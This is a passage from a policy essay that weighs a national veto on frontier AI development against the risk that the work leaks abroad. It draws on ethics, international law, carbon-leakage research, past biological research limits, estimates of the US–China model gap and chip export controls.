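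Murphy's critics think he protects the wrong people. *Fair shares and others' responsibilities* (2008) objects that people in desperate need shouldn't suffer for others' failings either, and that they suffer far more than a helper who does a little extra. Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, agrees that the extra work is unfair but blames the people who shirk. Suppose two children are drowning and two swimmers could each easily save one. If one swimmer does nothing and the other saves both children, the idle swimmer has wronged both a child and the other swimmer. Finley is inclined to agree with the philosopher Anja Karnein that this unfairness doesn't weaken the duty to save the second child. It may instead affect what the idle swimmer owes in compensation.

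Finley uses Italy as an example of a state. After a boat carrying about 500 migrants sank near Lampedusa in 2013, the Italian navy began a search and rescue programme that reportedly saved about 200,000 people in a year. Italy then asked the rest of the European Union to share the cost. In climate policy, Schwenkenbecher argues in *Bridging The Emissions Gap* that states which do their part should also make up for some of the states that don't. *The limits of nonideal duties* (2024) partly defends Murphy and notes that people who argue for taking up the slack often don't say where the duty ends.

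Frontier AI doesn't fit either side of this debate very well. Every migrant Italy rescued was safe whatever France did, and a country can cut its emissions further to offset another's. But a country that has stopped all its frontier work can't cut back further. It could only make up for rivals' work in other ways, for example by paying for safety research or better defences. If its developers were unusually careful, a duty to make up for reckless rivals might require them to keep working.

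A country's share would also be unclear. Miller (2013), in *Taking up the slack?*, considers people who can avert a harm together and can divide the responsibility fairly. No such division exists for frontier AI, and shares based on compute, population or wealth would differ greatly. Murphy notes a similar problem in climate treaties that set a collective goal without assigning each state its part. Such a goal commits states to little more than meeting again to work out the details.

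A veto is hardest to defend when partial restraint achieves nothing. Murphy observes that the idea of sharing burdens is most convincing when the burdens contribute to the benefits. If it takes six people to push a car uphill and only three turn up, a fourth can push as hard as the others and the car still won't move.

Murphy answers that an act which does no harm by itself can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that do harm together. This applies only if the other people's choices are still open. Suppose three countries must all stop to prevent a disaster, and each of the other two has an independent 20% chance of stopping. The third country's decision then has a 4% chance of deciding the outcome, which could be worth a large sacrifice if millions of lives are at stake. If the third country knows that the others will continue, the chance is zero, and on Murphy's account it does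 no wrong by continuing too. His version of the argument therefore still depends on effects.

In *Failing international climate politics and the fairness of going first*, Maltais gives another reason to act alone. He separates the burden of making cooperation possible from each state's share of the cooperation itself. He argues that powerful states can fairly bear more of this early burden, even if they expect others to do little in return at first. This argument would support a veto only if the veto made an agreement more likely, for instance by setting an example.

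### Who has consented to the risk

A panel that votes to continue exposes foreigners to a danger they had no vote on, while a vote to stop seems to expose nobody. Someone who thinks it is wrong to endanger others without their consent could therefore support a veto even if they knew nothing about rivals.

Leakage weakens this asymmetry. In the earlier example with 80% leakage, the veto raised total risk by 60 units. If a catastrophe would spread worldwide, foreigners face that extra risk too, and they had no vote on it either. The panel can reply that a foreign government approved the new work and bears the main responsibility for it. That may be true, but it is George's argument again, and people in a third country, who elect neither government, are in just as much danger whichever one gave permission.

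Citizens of the panel's country also remain exposed. A criminal can use a foreign model to attack their hospitals, and national borders would not contain an AI system that escaped human control abroad. Before the veto, these citizens could at least set safety conditions for some of the work that endangered them. Afterwards, even though they have refused their consent, more of their risk comes from developers they can't regulate.

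The asymmetry is more convincing when leakage is low. At 15% leakage, the same veto lowers total risk by 70 units, so foreigners and citizens are both safer. Even then, foreigners, who had no say in the veto, may lose medicines or other benefits that the stopped models would have brought.

Requiring everyone's actual consent would also forbid far too much, including most nuclear power stations near a border. A more plausible rule is that a country may impose only risks that foreigners could reasonably accept. But foreigners would presumably want to know which decision leaves them safer, so the panel would again need an estimate of leakage.

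Stilz (2024), in *Collective Self-Determination and International Authority in Climate Governance*, expects a lasting solution to climate change to require international institutions with authority over matters that countries have long decided for themselves. If frontier AI is similar, foreigners' lack of consent is a better argument for a body that represents them than for one country's veto. A national panel could invite foreign witnesses, but they would have no vote.

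### The legal duty to prevent harm abroad

Customary international law requires states to exercise due diligence (reasonable care) to prevent activities under their control from causing serious environmental harm in other countries. A typical case is factories polluting a river that flows into a neighbouring country. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law also obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction.

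The case for a veto begins with the precautionary principle. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked this principle to states' duty of due diligence, which it said applies as soon as there are plausible signs of a risk. Druzin and colleagues argue that the principle has since spread to public health and also applies to AI.

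Another argument for the veto rests on the right to life, which requires states to protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats, including threats from private companies. A threat doesn't have to be immediate. In 2022 the UN Human Rights Committee considered dangers from rising seas that were 10 to 15 years away. In 2017 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights found that states can be responsible for significant harm to people abroad when the cause lies in their own territory.

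Courts may not accept all of this. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle of international law. Druzin and colleagues want developers to have to prove their products are safe before selling them, but concede that this reading of the precautionary principle lacks enough international support. The cases they cite mostly involve pollution, medicines and physical hazards such as reservoirs, and experts agree far more about these than about AI and extinction.

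Even if the argument succeeds, it establishes a duty to regulate, not to stop. Courts let states choose the means, and in cases about dangerous activities they have required licensing, security and supervision. Druzin and colleagues don't say what form the regulation of AI should take. Under the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, member states must assess whether certain uses need a moratorium or ban, but don't have to impose one.

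The duty to prevent harm abroad mainly concerns activities that a state controls. If a foreign developer takes up work that the home state has stopped, the home state probably hasn't breached this duty. The duty might still apply if a company moves abroad but stays under the home state's effective control. States also have to cooperate on shared risks. In a 2001 dispute over a British nuclear fuel plant, the Law of the Sea tribunal found that prudence required Britain and Ireland to exchange information about the dangers. A government that stopped its own developers but refused to discuss the risks with other states would therefore have met only part of its obligations.

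### A veto known to raise global risk

Suppose the panel knows that its veto would raise total risk by 60 units, as in the 80% example, and that no other country would follow.

Responsibility for one's own acts still matters somewhat, even here. A country that licenses a system that then kills people has taken part in their deaths in a way it would not have by failing to stop someone else. But even Williams thought that Jim should probably shoot one prisoner to save nineteen. A panel that put everyone in more danger so that its own country would not be responsible for the harm would be open to Glover's criticism. Individual engineers could still reasonably refuse the work.

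The fair-share argument does not support a veto here, because the panel knows that rivals will continue and nobody will join in. The veto would also expose people at home and abroad to more risk without their consent. The legal duty remains, but it would require the state to supervise its developers, secure their models and negotiate with other governments. A veto that makes people less safe is hard to defend as a precaution, and the state must also protect its own population's lives.

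None of the four reasons justifies a veto that would certainly make the world much more dangerous. They matter more when the harm is small or uncertain. If a veto would raise total risk by 1 unit instead of 60, a country might reasonably accept the increase to avoid taking part in the work. If estimates of the veto's effect ranged from a 70-unit fall in risk to a 60-unit rise, reluctance to license something that could kill people in other countries might be enough reason to veto it.

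Giving a panel the power to stop frontier work is easier to justify than using that power whatever rivals do. A panel with a veto could let the work continue under strict conditions and review its decision later. Its members could also refuse a risk that companies wanted to take for profit, which would be valuable even if rivals never slowed down. But they would need evidence about leakage to tell whether a refusal would make anyone safer.

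## How much activity moved abroad under past national limits

No country has stopped its frontier AI developers, so evidence about leakage must come from limits on other activities. Economists have measured leakage most carefully for carbon emissions. Limits on biological research provide less quantitative evidence, but they resemble a veto on AI more closely, and in one American city a group of residents helped set them.

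### How carbon leaks

When a country charges its steelmakers for their emissions, foreign steelmakers can undercut them and win their customers, and companies may build their next plant abroad. Carbon also leaks through fuel markets. If Europe burns less coal and gas, world prices fall and other countries burn more. The charge can also reduce emissions abroad, because foreign companies may adopt the cleaner methods that European companies developed to avoid it. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) adds changes in people's incomes as another channel, though the studies it reviewed disagree about whether these raise or lower emissions elsewhere.

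A national veto on frontier AI could have similar effects. Foreign developers might win customers and investors from the companies that stopped, and might pay less for chips. Safety techniques can spread abroad as clean technology does, but companies that have stopped building frontier models would probably invent fewer of them.

Emissions can also rise abroad without any trade. Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, considered what happens when one country cuts a shared pollutant by more than its own interest requires. The other country still looks after itself, so it cuts until one more unit of cuts would cost it more than it gained. If pollution does less harm per unit when there is less of it, the first country's effort makes further cuts less valuable to the second, which then cuts less. In a simple model of this kind,

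leakage rate = b/(b + c),

where b is how fast the second country's benefit from another unit of cuts falls as the combined cut grows, and c is how fast its cost per unit rises as it cuts more. With b = 1 and c = 3, the rate is 25%. It always lies between 0 and 100%, so total emissions fall, but by less than the first country's cut.

Hoel found that total emissions could rise if one country committed to a cut before negotiating with the other. The worse a country would do if the talks failed, the less it can demand in them. A country that has already committed to a large cut has less left to offer, so the other loses less if the talks collapse. Suppose two countries would have agreed to cut 40 units each. One commits to 30 beforehand, and in the eventual deal it cuts 45 and the other only 20, for a total of 65 units instead of 80. This result assumes that the early commitment is binding,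 the other government is purely self-interested, and the deal follows bargaining strength. A panel that stopped frontier work shortly before talks with a rival would run the same risk.

*Free trade and global warming* (Copeland and Taylor, 2005) divides the other country's response into free riding of the kind Hoel described, leakage through trade, and an income effect. If the other country grows richer from the business it gains, its people may want a cleaner environment and accept stricter rules. This income effect can outweigh the other two.

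### What the models predict

Most estimates of carbon leakage come from models that economists build before a policy starts. *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2013) combined 310 estimates from 25 studies. Without border charges, leakage rates typically ranged from 5% to 25%, with a mean of 14%. With them, the range was −5% to 15% and the mean was 6%. Border charges would not be expected to remove all leakage, because they do little to stop other countries from burning cheaper fuel.

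Chen and colleagues reviewed a different set of 25 modelling studies, all of emissions trading systems, in which a government caps emissions and companies trade permits. Leakage rates ranged from about −8% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. This is nearly twice Branger and Quirion's mean, but it doesn't show that leakage has increased, because many of the newer studies cover only electricity or a few polluting industries, where leakage tends to be high. Whole-economy models gave rates about 17 percentage points lower than the others, whereas Branger and Quirion found that they gave higher rates. The choice of model therefore affects the estimates in ways that reviewers can't yet explain.

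Leakage is lower when more countries take part. In the studies that Chen and colleagues compared, covering another 10% of the world's emissions lowered the leakage rate by almost five percentage points. In one model, leakage from European industry would fall from 28% to 3% if China joined the EU's effort. The level of the carbon price explained almost none of the variation in leakage rates.

### What happened after emissions trading began

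The EU started its emissions trading system in 2005, so economists can now compare the predictions with what companies did. Chen and colleagues pooled the results of the more reliable studies. They found no statistically significant effect on international trade, and no sign that multinational companies had shifted emissions from their European sites to those elsewhere.

Studies of the EU's emissions permits are weaker evidence of low leakage than they seem. For most of the years studied, the EU gave vulnerable industries large numbers of free permits, so many companies paid little for their emissions. Recessions and electricity prices probably affected trade more than the permits did. The studies therefore show that industries mostly stayed when the government protected them from the cost, which a veto would not do for AI developers.

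Emissions trading did shift investment. Studies of French and German companies found that it led them to invest more outside the system, especially in industries that trade heavily or need little expensive equipment. China's regional pilot schemes had the same effect, although their permits cost only about $5 a tonne on average and the study covered about four years. These studies counted things such as new subsidiaries, so their results are not leakage rates. But they suggest leakage can build up slowly through decisions about where to expand, while existing plants keep running and trade figures barely change.

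Emissions leaked more easily from electricity generation than from manufacturing, because power companies could buy from neighbouring states over existing lines. One model estimated a leakage rate of 45% for California's trading system. Another estimated 42% for the American switch from coal to gas, but the total might exceed 100% once growing coal exports and gas production were included, according to the same study. After-the-fact studies also found signs of leakage, though with wide margins of error. Frontier AI may resemble electricity more than steel, because a developer can rent computing power in another country and receive the results over a cable.

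Leakage was negative in at least one case. Companies covered by the emissions trading systems in Tokyo and neighbouring Saitama also cut emissions at sites the rules did not cover, perhaps because they used the same energy-saving methods everywhere.

### How a limit can draw resources home

*Negative Leakage* (Fullerton, Karney and Baylis, 2011) describes another way for emissions to fall abroad. A carbon tax makes companies replace some fuel with cleaner equipment, such as wind turbines. They fund this with capital that would otherwise have gone to the untaxed region, so industry there shrinks a little and its emissions fall too.

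The argument rests on three assumptions. Buyers must not regard the two regions' goods as identical, or they would all switch to the untaxed ones. Companies must be able to replace carbon with capital or labour, and this capital or labour must be free to move between the regions.

Let g measure how readily buyers switch to the untaxed region's goods, and a how readily taxed companies replace carbon with capital. Fullerton and colleagues illustrate their model with half of all capital in each region and carbon making up half of the taxed companies' costs. A 10% rise in the tax then changes emissions in the untaxed region by

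2.5% × (g − a).

If g = 0.5 and a = 2, the model's equations imply that emissions fall by 3.75% in the untaxed region and by 16.25% in the taxed region. If the two regions started with equal emissions, the leakage rate would be −3.75/16.25, or about −23%. If buyers switch more readily than companies can clean up, so that g is larger than a, leakage is positive again.

These numbers show only that negative leakage is possible, and carbon makes up far less than half of most companies' costs. In *Leakage, Welfare, and Cost-Effectiveness of Carbon Policy*, Baylis, Fullerton and Karney showed that whenever leakage is negative in this model, the tax leaves people worse off, before counting the benefit of less pollution.

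For AI, this mechanism supports strict conditions better than it supports a halt. If a panel let frontier work continue but required much more safety research for every model, home developers would need more researchers and computing power for the same output, and might leave less for developers abroad. A halt would instead free those researchers and chips for others to use.

### The EU's border charge in 2026

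The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism is the first large border charge on carbon. It covers cement, iron and steel, aluminium, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. For two years importers only had to report emissions, but the mechanism began to impose costs on 1 January 2026. Importers must now buy certificates at a price linked to that of the EU's own permits. Sales of certificates for 2026 imports don't start until February 2027, and the first annual declarations are due in September 2027.

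The border charge will grow as the EU withdraws free permits from its own producers of the same goods. These producers lose only 2.5% of their free permits in 2026 and will not lose the last until 2034, so it is too early to check the models' prediction that border charges cut leakage by more than half. The charge also does not help European companies that lose sales in other countries, where their competitors still pay no carbon price.

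### The citizens who judged genetic research in Cambridge

Limits on research can forbid an activity, as a national veto would, while carbon rules make it more expensive. In the 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that the technique, called recombinant DNA, might create dangerous new microbes. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued safety guidelines for the work it funded, with four levels of physical containment from P1 to P4. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the city's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings on it.

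In July the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on experiments that required P3 or P4 containment, according to *Current Opinion*, published by Science for the People, a group of left-wing scientists that had helped raise the alarm. At the same meeting the council asked for a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, which the city manager, James Sullivan, set up in August. The council later extended the moratorium for another three months.

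Sullivan picked nine residents for the board, and Cramer lists all nine in *Sullivan Names Nine Residents To Sit On DNA Review Panel*. The city's health commissioner took the chair. The others included a nurse, an infectious disease doctor, a structural engineer, a nun who worked with a local hospital, a former mayor, and Sheldon Krimsky, who taught environmental policy at Tufts University. In a letter to the council, Sullivan explained that he had decided against a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two sides would spend their time trying to win over the rest (City of Cambridge (1976)). He had also decided against a board of biologists because they were the people who disagreed. Sullivan chose the members himself, so the board was not a citizen panel drawn by lottery.

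The panel had to consider whether P3 research might harm public health in the city. It could hire scientific consultants, request laboratory plans and question the universities' safety committees, but it could only advise. After about 75 hours of testimony, its members reached a unanimous verdict, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. They recommended allowing P3 research under stricter rules than the NIH's, including health monitoring for laboratory workers. In February 1977 the council made their recommendations law, banned P4 work, and created a permanent committee to oversee the universities.

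The board paid no attention to leakage, writing in its report that the fear of researchers leaving after a ban "was never an issue in the deliberations", as Scheffler (2025) recounts in *Asilomar Goes Underground*. It saw this as a strength of having ordinary citizens as members, because they had no stake in the universities' success. Ignoring leakage made sense for a local hazard, since residents worried about a microbe escaping into Cambridge's sewers were safer if the experiment took place elsewhere. A panel worried about AI that could cause harm across borders could not assume that moving the work abroad would make its citizens safer.

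### Scientists who left and companies that came

Some research moved. Until Harvard finished its laboratory, its biologists borrowed space at MIT, at Cold Spring Harbor in New York and further away. The chemist Walter Gilbert feared that the Cambridge rules would delay him, so he took important gene-cloning experiments to Porton Down, the British government's biological warfare laboratory. David Baltimore, a Nobel Prize winner at MIT, complained that the city prohibited work that the NIH allowed. In each case the scientists kept their posts and moved, or wanted to move, particular experiments. Nobody seems to have counted how many experiments moved.

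Industry reacted differently. Gilbert also co-founded Biogen, a biotechnology company based in Switzerland, which looked for an American laboratory in 1980. One investor warned that Cambridge's committee would limit its work. But Biogen's scientific advisers wanted to be close to Harvard and MIT, and its managers worried that neighbouring cities might still introduce their own rules. Cambridge had already debated the issue and, a Biogen lawyer told The Harvard Crimson (1980), decided to permit research under strict guidelines.

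Biogen had hoped for more settled rules, but two weeks after it announced its plans, the council decided that manufacturing raised new questions and recalled the review board. Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but objected to applying for a new permit every year, because it was about to spend millions of dollars on the site. The council agreed to annual inspections instead and passed the revised law 8–1 in April 1981.

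Another company, the Genetics Institute, first tried Somerville, a neighbouring city with no rules on recombinant DNA. Residents objected, and the city refused it a permit. It also met opposition in Boston, and settled in Cambridge in 1982. About 90 communities in the Boston area now have regulations similar to Cambridge's, and the area has the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that Cambridge's strict law anchored the industry by creating an unexpectedly business-friendly environment.

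California's experience supports the more familiar view that companies avoid strict regulation. Genentech chose an industrial suburb of San Francisco partly because it feared that other cities would bring in rules, and Cetus put its recombinant DNA laboratories outside Berkeley for the same reason. In 1982 the *New York Times* attributed the biotechnology industry's rapid early growth in California to looser regulation. Strict rules would hardly have attracted Biogen to Cambridge without the city's two great universities, which could not move.

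The Cambridge evidence is therefore encouraging for a panel that sets clear conditions, at least where developers have other strong reasons to stay. We can learn much less from it about a long halt, because the moratorium lasted six months and covered one city, and the companies arrived only after the city had decided to let the work continue.

### American limits on stem-cell funding

A better-measured case began in August 2001, when President George W. Bush restricted federal money for research on human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into almost any kind of cell in the body. Scientists could use federal grants to study cell lines that already existed, but not to create or study new ones. Private donors, companies and states could still pay for any research that state law allowed.

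Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, used citations to estimate the policy's effect. They counted how many papers by American and foreign authors cited 16 of the field's founding papers each year. To estimate what would have happened without the policy, they did the same for founding papers on RNA interference, a way of switching genes off. That field also took off in 1998 after an American discovery, but faced no new restrictions. If the American share of stem-cell work fell while the American share of RNA interference work did not, the policy was the likely reason.

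Relative to foreign output, American stem-cell output was 59% lower than expected in 2002 and 2003, and 29% lower on average from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant. Scientists at the 25 leading American universities recovered almost completely, probably because they could raise private money. Work with foreign partners was also less affected than work by Americans alone.

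The 59% compares one country with the rest, so it doesn't show how much work moved abroad. Suppose that America and other countries each produced 100 papers a year before a restriction, and that American output then fell to 60% of foreign output. If foreign scientists still produced 100 papers, the Americans produced 60, and leakage was zero. If the totals were instead 75 American and 125 foreign papers, an extra foreign paper had replaced each lost American one, and leakage was 100%. Furman and colleagues found no significant change in worldwide stem-cell output relative to RNA interference, so there was no obvious foreign boom, although a comparison based on 16 papers could miss a moderate one.

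In *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015) counted all 1,847 papers they could find on human embryonic stem cells up to 2010. Americans contributed to 34% of them, the same share as in RNA interference research and slightly more than in other stem-cell research. The researchers concluded that the US policy had no significant overall effect, which is consistent with a sharp fall followed by a recovery.

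The two studies differ over what caused the recovery. Vakili and colleagues emphasize state funding, and found that American work became concentrated in states such as California and Massachusetts. Furman and colleagues point out that the recovery began before much of that money arrived. Either way, much of the displaced work may have found new funding inside the United States. An AI veto would prevent this, since it would apply to privately funded work and in every state.

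Countries that restricted the research itself offer a closer parallel. Vakili and colleagues classed ten countries, including Germany, Italy and Japan, as constrained, mostly because they had made some or all research on human embryonic stem cells illegal. These countries produced 11% of papers on human embryonic stem cells, compared with 28% of other stem-cell papers. Countries with flexible rules produced 54% of papers on human embryonic stem cells and 43% of other stem-cell papers. South Korea, Israel and Singapore did much better in human embryonic stem-cell research than in other stem-cell research.

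These figures probably reflect some replacement, but they can't be used to calculate a leakage rate either. Shares add up to 100%, so when one group of countries publishes less, the others' shares rise even if they publish nothing extra. Some of the countries with flexible rules might have specialised in this research anyway. Interviews provide more direct evidence that foreigners saw an opening. Researchers in China, India and Brazil said that political disputes in the United States and elsewhere gave them a real chance to make a difference in the field.

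The effect was strongest in the work that the American policy targeted. The United States lost ground in creating new cell lines, while countries with flexible policies increased their share, especially between 2002 and 2005. American scientists responded by working with partners in those countries. This combined relocation and replacement, because the Americans kept taking part while foreign laboratories did the restricted work and gained the skills.

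### The pause on virus research

From October 2014 to December 2017, the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause affected only about 20 projects, and the NIH let around half of them continue. The pause also applied to foreign laboratories that relied on American grants, which left fewer places to move the work.

No study appears to have measured whether the experiments moved. Critics often mention American support for coronavirus research in Wuhan, but that grant began in June 2014, before the pause, so its existence is not evidence of leakage. The case mainly shows that a country can restrain work abroad that it funds, which is little help with foreign AI companies that raise their own money.

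### How frontier AI differs from carbon and biology

Frontier AI differs from both precedents in ways that push the leakage rate in opposite directions.

| | Carbon | Biological research | Frontier AI | Effect on AI leakage, compared with carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | Plants stay put for decades | Scientists and samples travel | Code and weights travel, but data centres don't | Higher, if there is spare computing power abroad |
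| Number of producers | Many thousands | Laboratories in dozens of countries | A few companies, mostly in two countries | Lower, but less predictable |
| Learning between rivals | Cleaner methods spread | Published methods spread | Followers copy the leader's models | Lower, if the leader stops |
| Prize for being first | Small | Patents and prestige | Possibly lasting economic and military power | Higher |

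AI development can move abroad faster than most polluting industries can. A steelmaker that leaves Europe has to build a new plant, while an AI company that already rents data centres abroad could transfer its code in a day if the law allowed it and chips were available. Over a longer period, the comparison depends on how quickly other countries can build data centres and attract staff.

Frontier AI has few producers, which makes stopped work harder to replace. Almost any country can burn more coal, and many could train stem-cell biologists, but few have a company that could take over the most advanced AI work. But having few producers also makes the outcome more extreme. If there is a one-in-five chance that a foreign company replaces all the stopped work, and otherwise none of it moves, the expected leakage rate is 20%, though the actual rate will be either 0 or 100%.

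A foreign company that copies a European company's cleaner furnace reduces its emissions, while a Chinese developer that copies an American model gains abilities that may be dangerous. Copying therefore lowers carbon leakage while the restraint continues, but it can lower AI leakage only if the restraint cuts off something that rivals still need. Stem-cell research suggests how a restraint might fail to do that. The founding papers and the first cell lines were already available in 2001, so foreign laboratories could build on them without waiting for new American work.

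The biggest difference between frontier AI and these past cases is probably the reward for being first. A foreign steelmaker that wins a European customer earns the profit on that customer's orders, but the next customer is no easier to win. A foreign developer that takes the lead in AI might keep it, and its government might supply money and chips for reasons other than profit. Researchers abroad saw an opportunity in the American stem-cell limits even though the reward was mostly scientific credit and possible treatments. Rivals would have a much stronger reason to respond to a halt in frontier AI.

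Nobody has measured how large these effects are, so adding them up can't show whether AI would leak more or less than carbon. The carbon estimates may not apply to AI, because they come from models of how companies respond when polluting becomes more expensive and most of them keep producing. A veto would leave the country's companies with no frontier work to do at home. The models also rely on decades of data about how buyers switch between domestic and foreign goods, and frontier AI has no comparable record. If AI did leak at the mean carbon rates of 14% or 27%, a veto would seem to make the world safer, because both are below the break-even rate of about 42% implied by the safety grades of American and Chinese companies.

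Even a correct leakage percentage for AI would not show how much of a veto's benefit remained. Carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it is released, so a country that leaks 14% of its cuts still achieves 86% of the benefit. AI training runs, however, differ in risk. If a veto stopped 100 training runs and 14 new ones began abroad, the remaining risk would depend on which 14 they were, how carefully the developers carried them out, and whether one of them produced the system that the panel had wanted to prevent.

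## Whether foreign developers can take up the stopped work

A foreign developer could build the system that a panel had stopped only if it were close behind and able to get the chips, knowledge and staff. Most measurements compare America with China, which together have nearly all the leading developers. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, American developers have built every frontier model since 2023, although it lists Google DeepMind as both American and British.

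### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch's Capabilities Index puts many test results on a single scale, adjusting for each test's difficulty. To measure how many months Chinese models trail American ones on a given day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model and finds the last date when the best American model at the time scored no more than one point higher. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook OpenAI's GPT-4, which had come out 14 months earlier.

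The gap may have narrowed since then. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses the same index to compare open-weight models with closed ones from January to May 2026. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the result is a reasonable guide to China's position. The four-month estimate counts an open model as having matched an older closed one unless the closed one was better by a statistically significant margin. Requiring the open model to have the higher score would raise the estimate to six months. The open models also scored 8 points lower on average. Epoch AI found that the top score had been rising by 14 points a year, so 8 points is about seven months of progress.

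The US government's testers found a longer gap. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4, the most capable Chinese model it had tested by April, about eight months behind the frontier. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model was only about two months behind. CAISI picked its tests before seeing the results, and two of them use unpublished questions, which makes it harder to train a model to pass them.

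Eight months can mean a big difference in ability. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12.5 times as high (3^2.3). On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 would succeed about 7% of the time.

In July 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat the best public American models at building web pages, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted this with earlier estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the blogger scaling01 answered that they had not, and estimated a gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months from preliminary scores on Epoch's index. The gap was 1.2 to 1.6 months on an index by the company Artificial Analysis, but 58% of that index's weight is on short coding problems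 and tasks for agents, where Chinese models do well.

| Measured by | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Edwards and Emberson | Best open-weight and closed models, January–May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | 8 months, or 2 on DeepSeek's own choice of tests |
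| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026, Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026, Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

Newspapers often report the AI gap between the US and China as a percentage. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6% for June, down from 9% in May. The Next Web (2026) reported 2.7% in April, and the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3% in October. These figures can't be converted into months, because the best models already score near the maximum on many tests.

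It is more useful for a panel to know how long a follower would take to reach the point where the leader stopped. scaling01 estimated this for Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic released to selected users in April 2026. The estimate was just under nine months after that release based on Moonshot's and Z.ai's own rates of progress, and 11 months, with a range of about nine to 14, based on the trend for all Chinese models. Both forecasts assume that Chinese developers keep improving at their past rate, which they achieved while they had new American models to learn from.

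All these figures also leave out unreleased models. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview six weeks before its release, and scaling01 suspected in July that American companies were holding back their most capable models, so the true gap is probably longer than the published one.

The gap in dangerous abilities can differ from the gap in general ability. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the best American models gained full control of the target software in 20 of 41 tasks on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Yet in one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder reports that UK AISI had earlier estimated that open models were four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. For a panel trying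 to keep such attacks out of reach, whether a foreign model could already carry them out would matter more than whose models were ahead.

### The chips that rivals would need

RAND estimates that America has 77% of computing capacity and China has 12%, which leaves 11% for everyone else. Suppose that frontier development used 20 of America's 77 percentage points. If they used all their chips for it, Chinese companies could replace 60% of that work, and the remaining countries together could replace 55%. Most of those chips are already in use, so rivals would need to find more.

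Chinese developers could buy some American AI chips legally. America still bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. But in January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse export licences for Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips, and began to judge each application separately (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), applicants must certify, among other things, that there is enough supply in the United States. An American veto would make that easier to certify, because the companies it stopped would need fewer chips. Unless the government tightened the policy at the same time, the veto could help Chinese developers buy chips.

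Chinese companies have also rented American chips in other countries. Export rules covered shipping chips but mostly didn't cover using them over the internet, so a developer in Beijing could train a model in a Malaysian data centre without importing anything. The Commerce Department moved to close this route in November 2026. The Associated Press reporter Tang (2026) explains in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that data centres abroad that serve companies from China and certain other countries must now identify who uses their chips. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also face extra licensing. Johnson (2026) describes the measure in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* as an interim final rule, so the department may still revise it.

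China makes its own chips too, though fewer and weaker ones. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Output has probably grown since, but Epoch AI expected China to need more than two or three years to have a real chance of catching up in chip production.

### What evasion shows about national limits

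America's chip export controls are the closest thing to a test of whether one country can limit AI development beyond its borders. Chinese developers have found ways around them since the controls began in October 2022.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Smuggling could therefore have been a minor source of chips or one comparable to Huawei.

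According to Tang, Megaspeed International is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China in violation of export controls. The Singapore company supplies Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. Even if the suspicion is true, one company's case does not help to estimate how many chips reach China despite the controls.

Companies can also escape a limit because they misunderstand it or officials don't enforce it. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, wherever it operates. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated this requirement in May 2026. Quartz (2026) reports doubts about whether Chinese companies had bought Nvidia's best chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. The opportunity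 arose after the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce a broader rule on chip exports.

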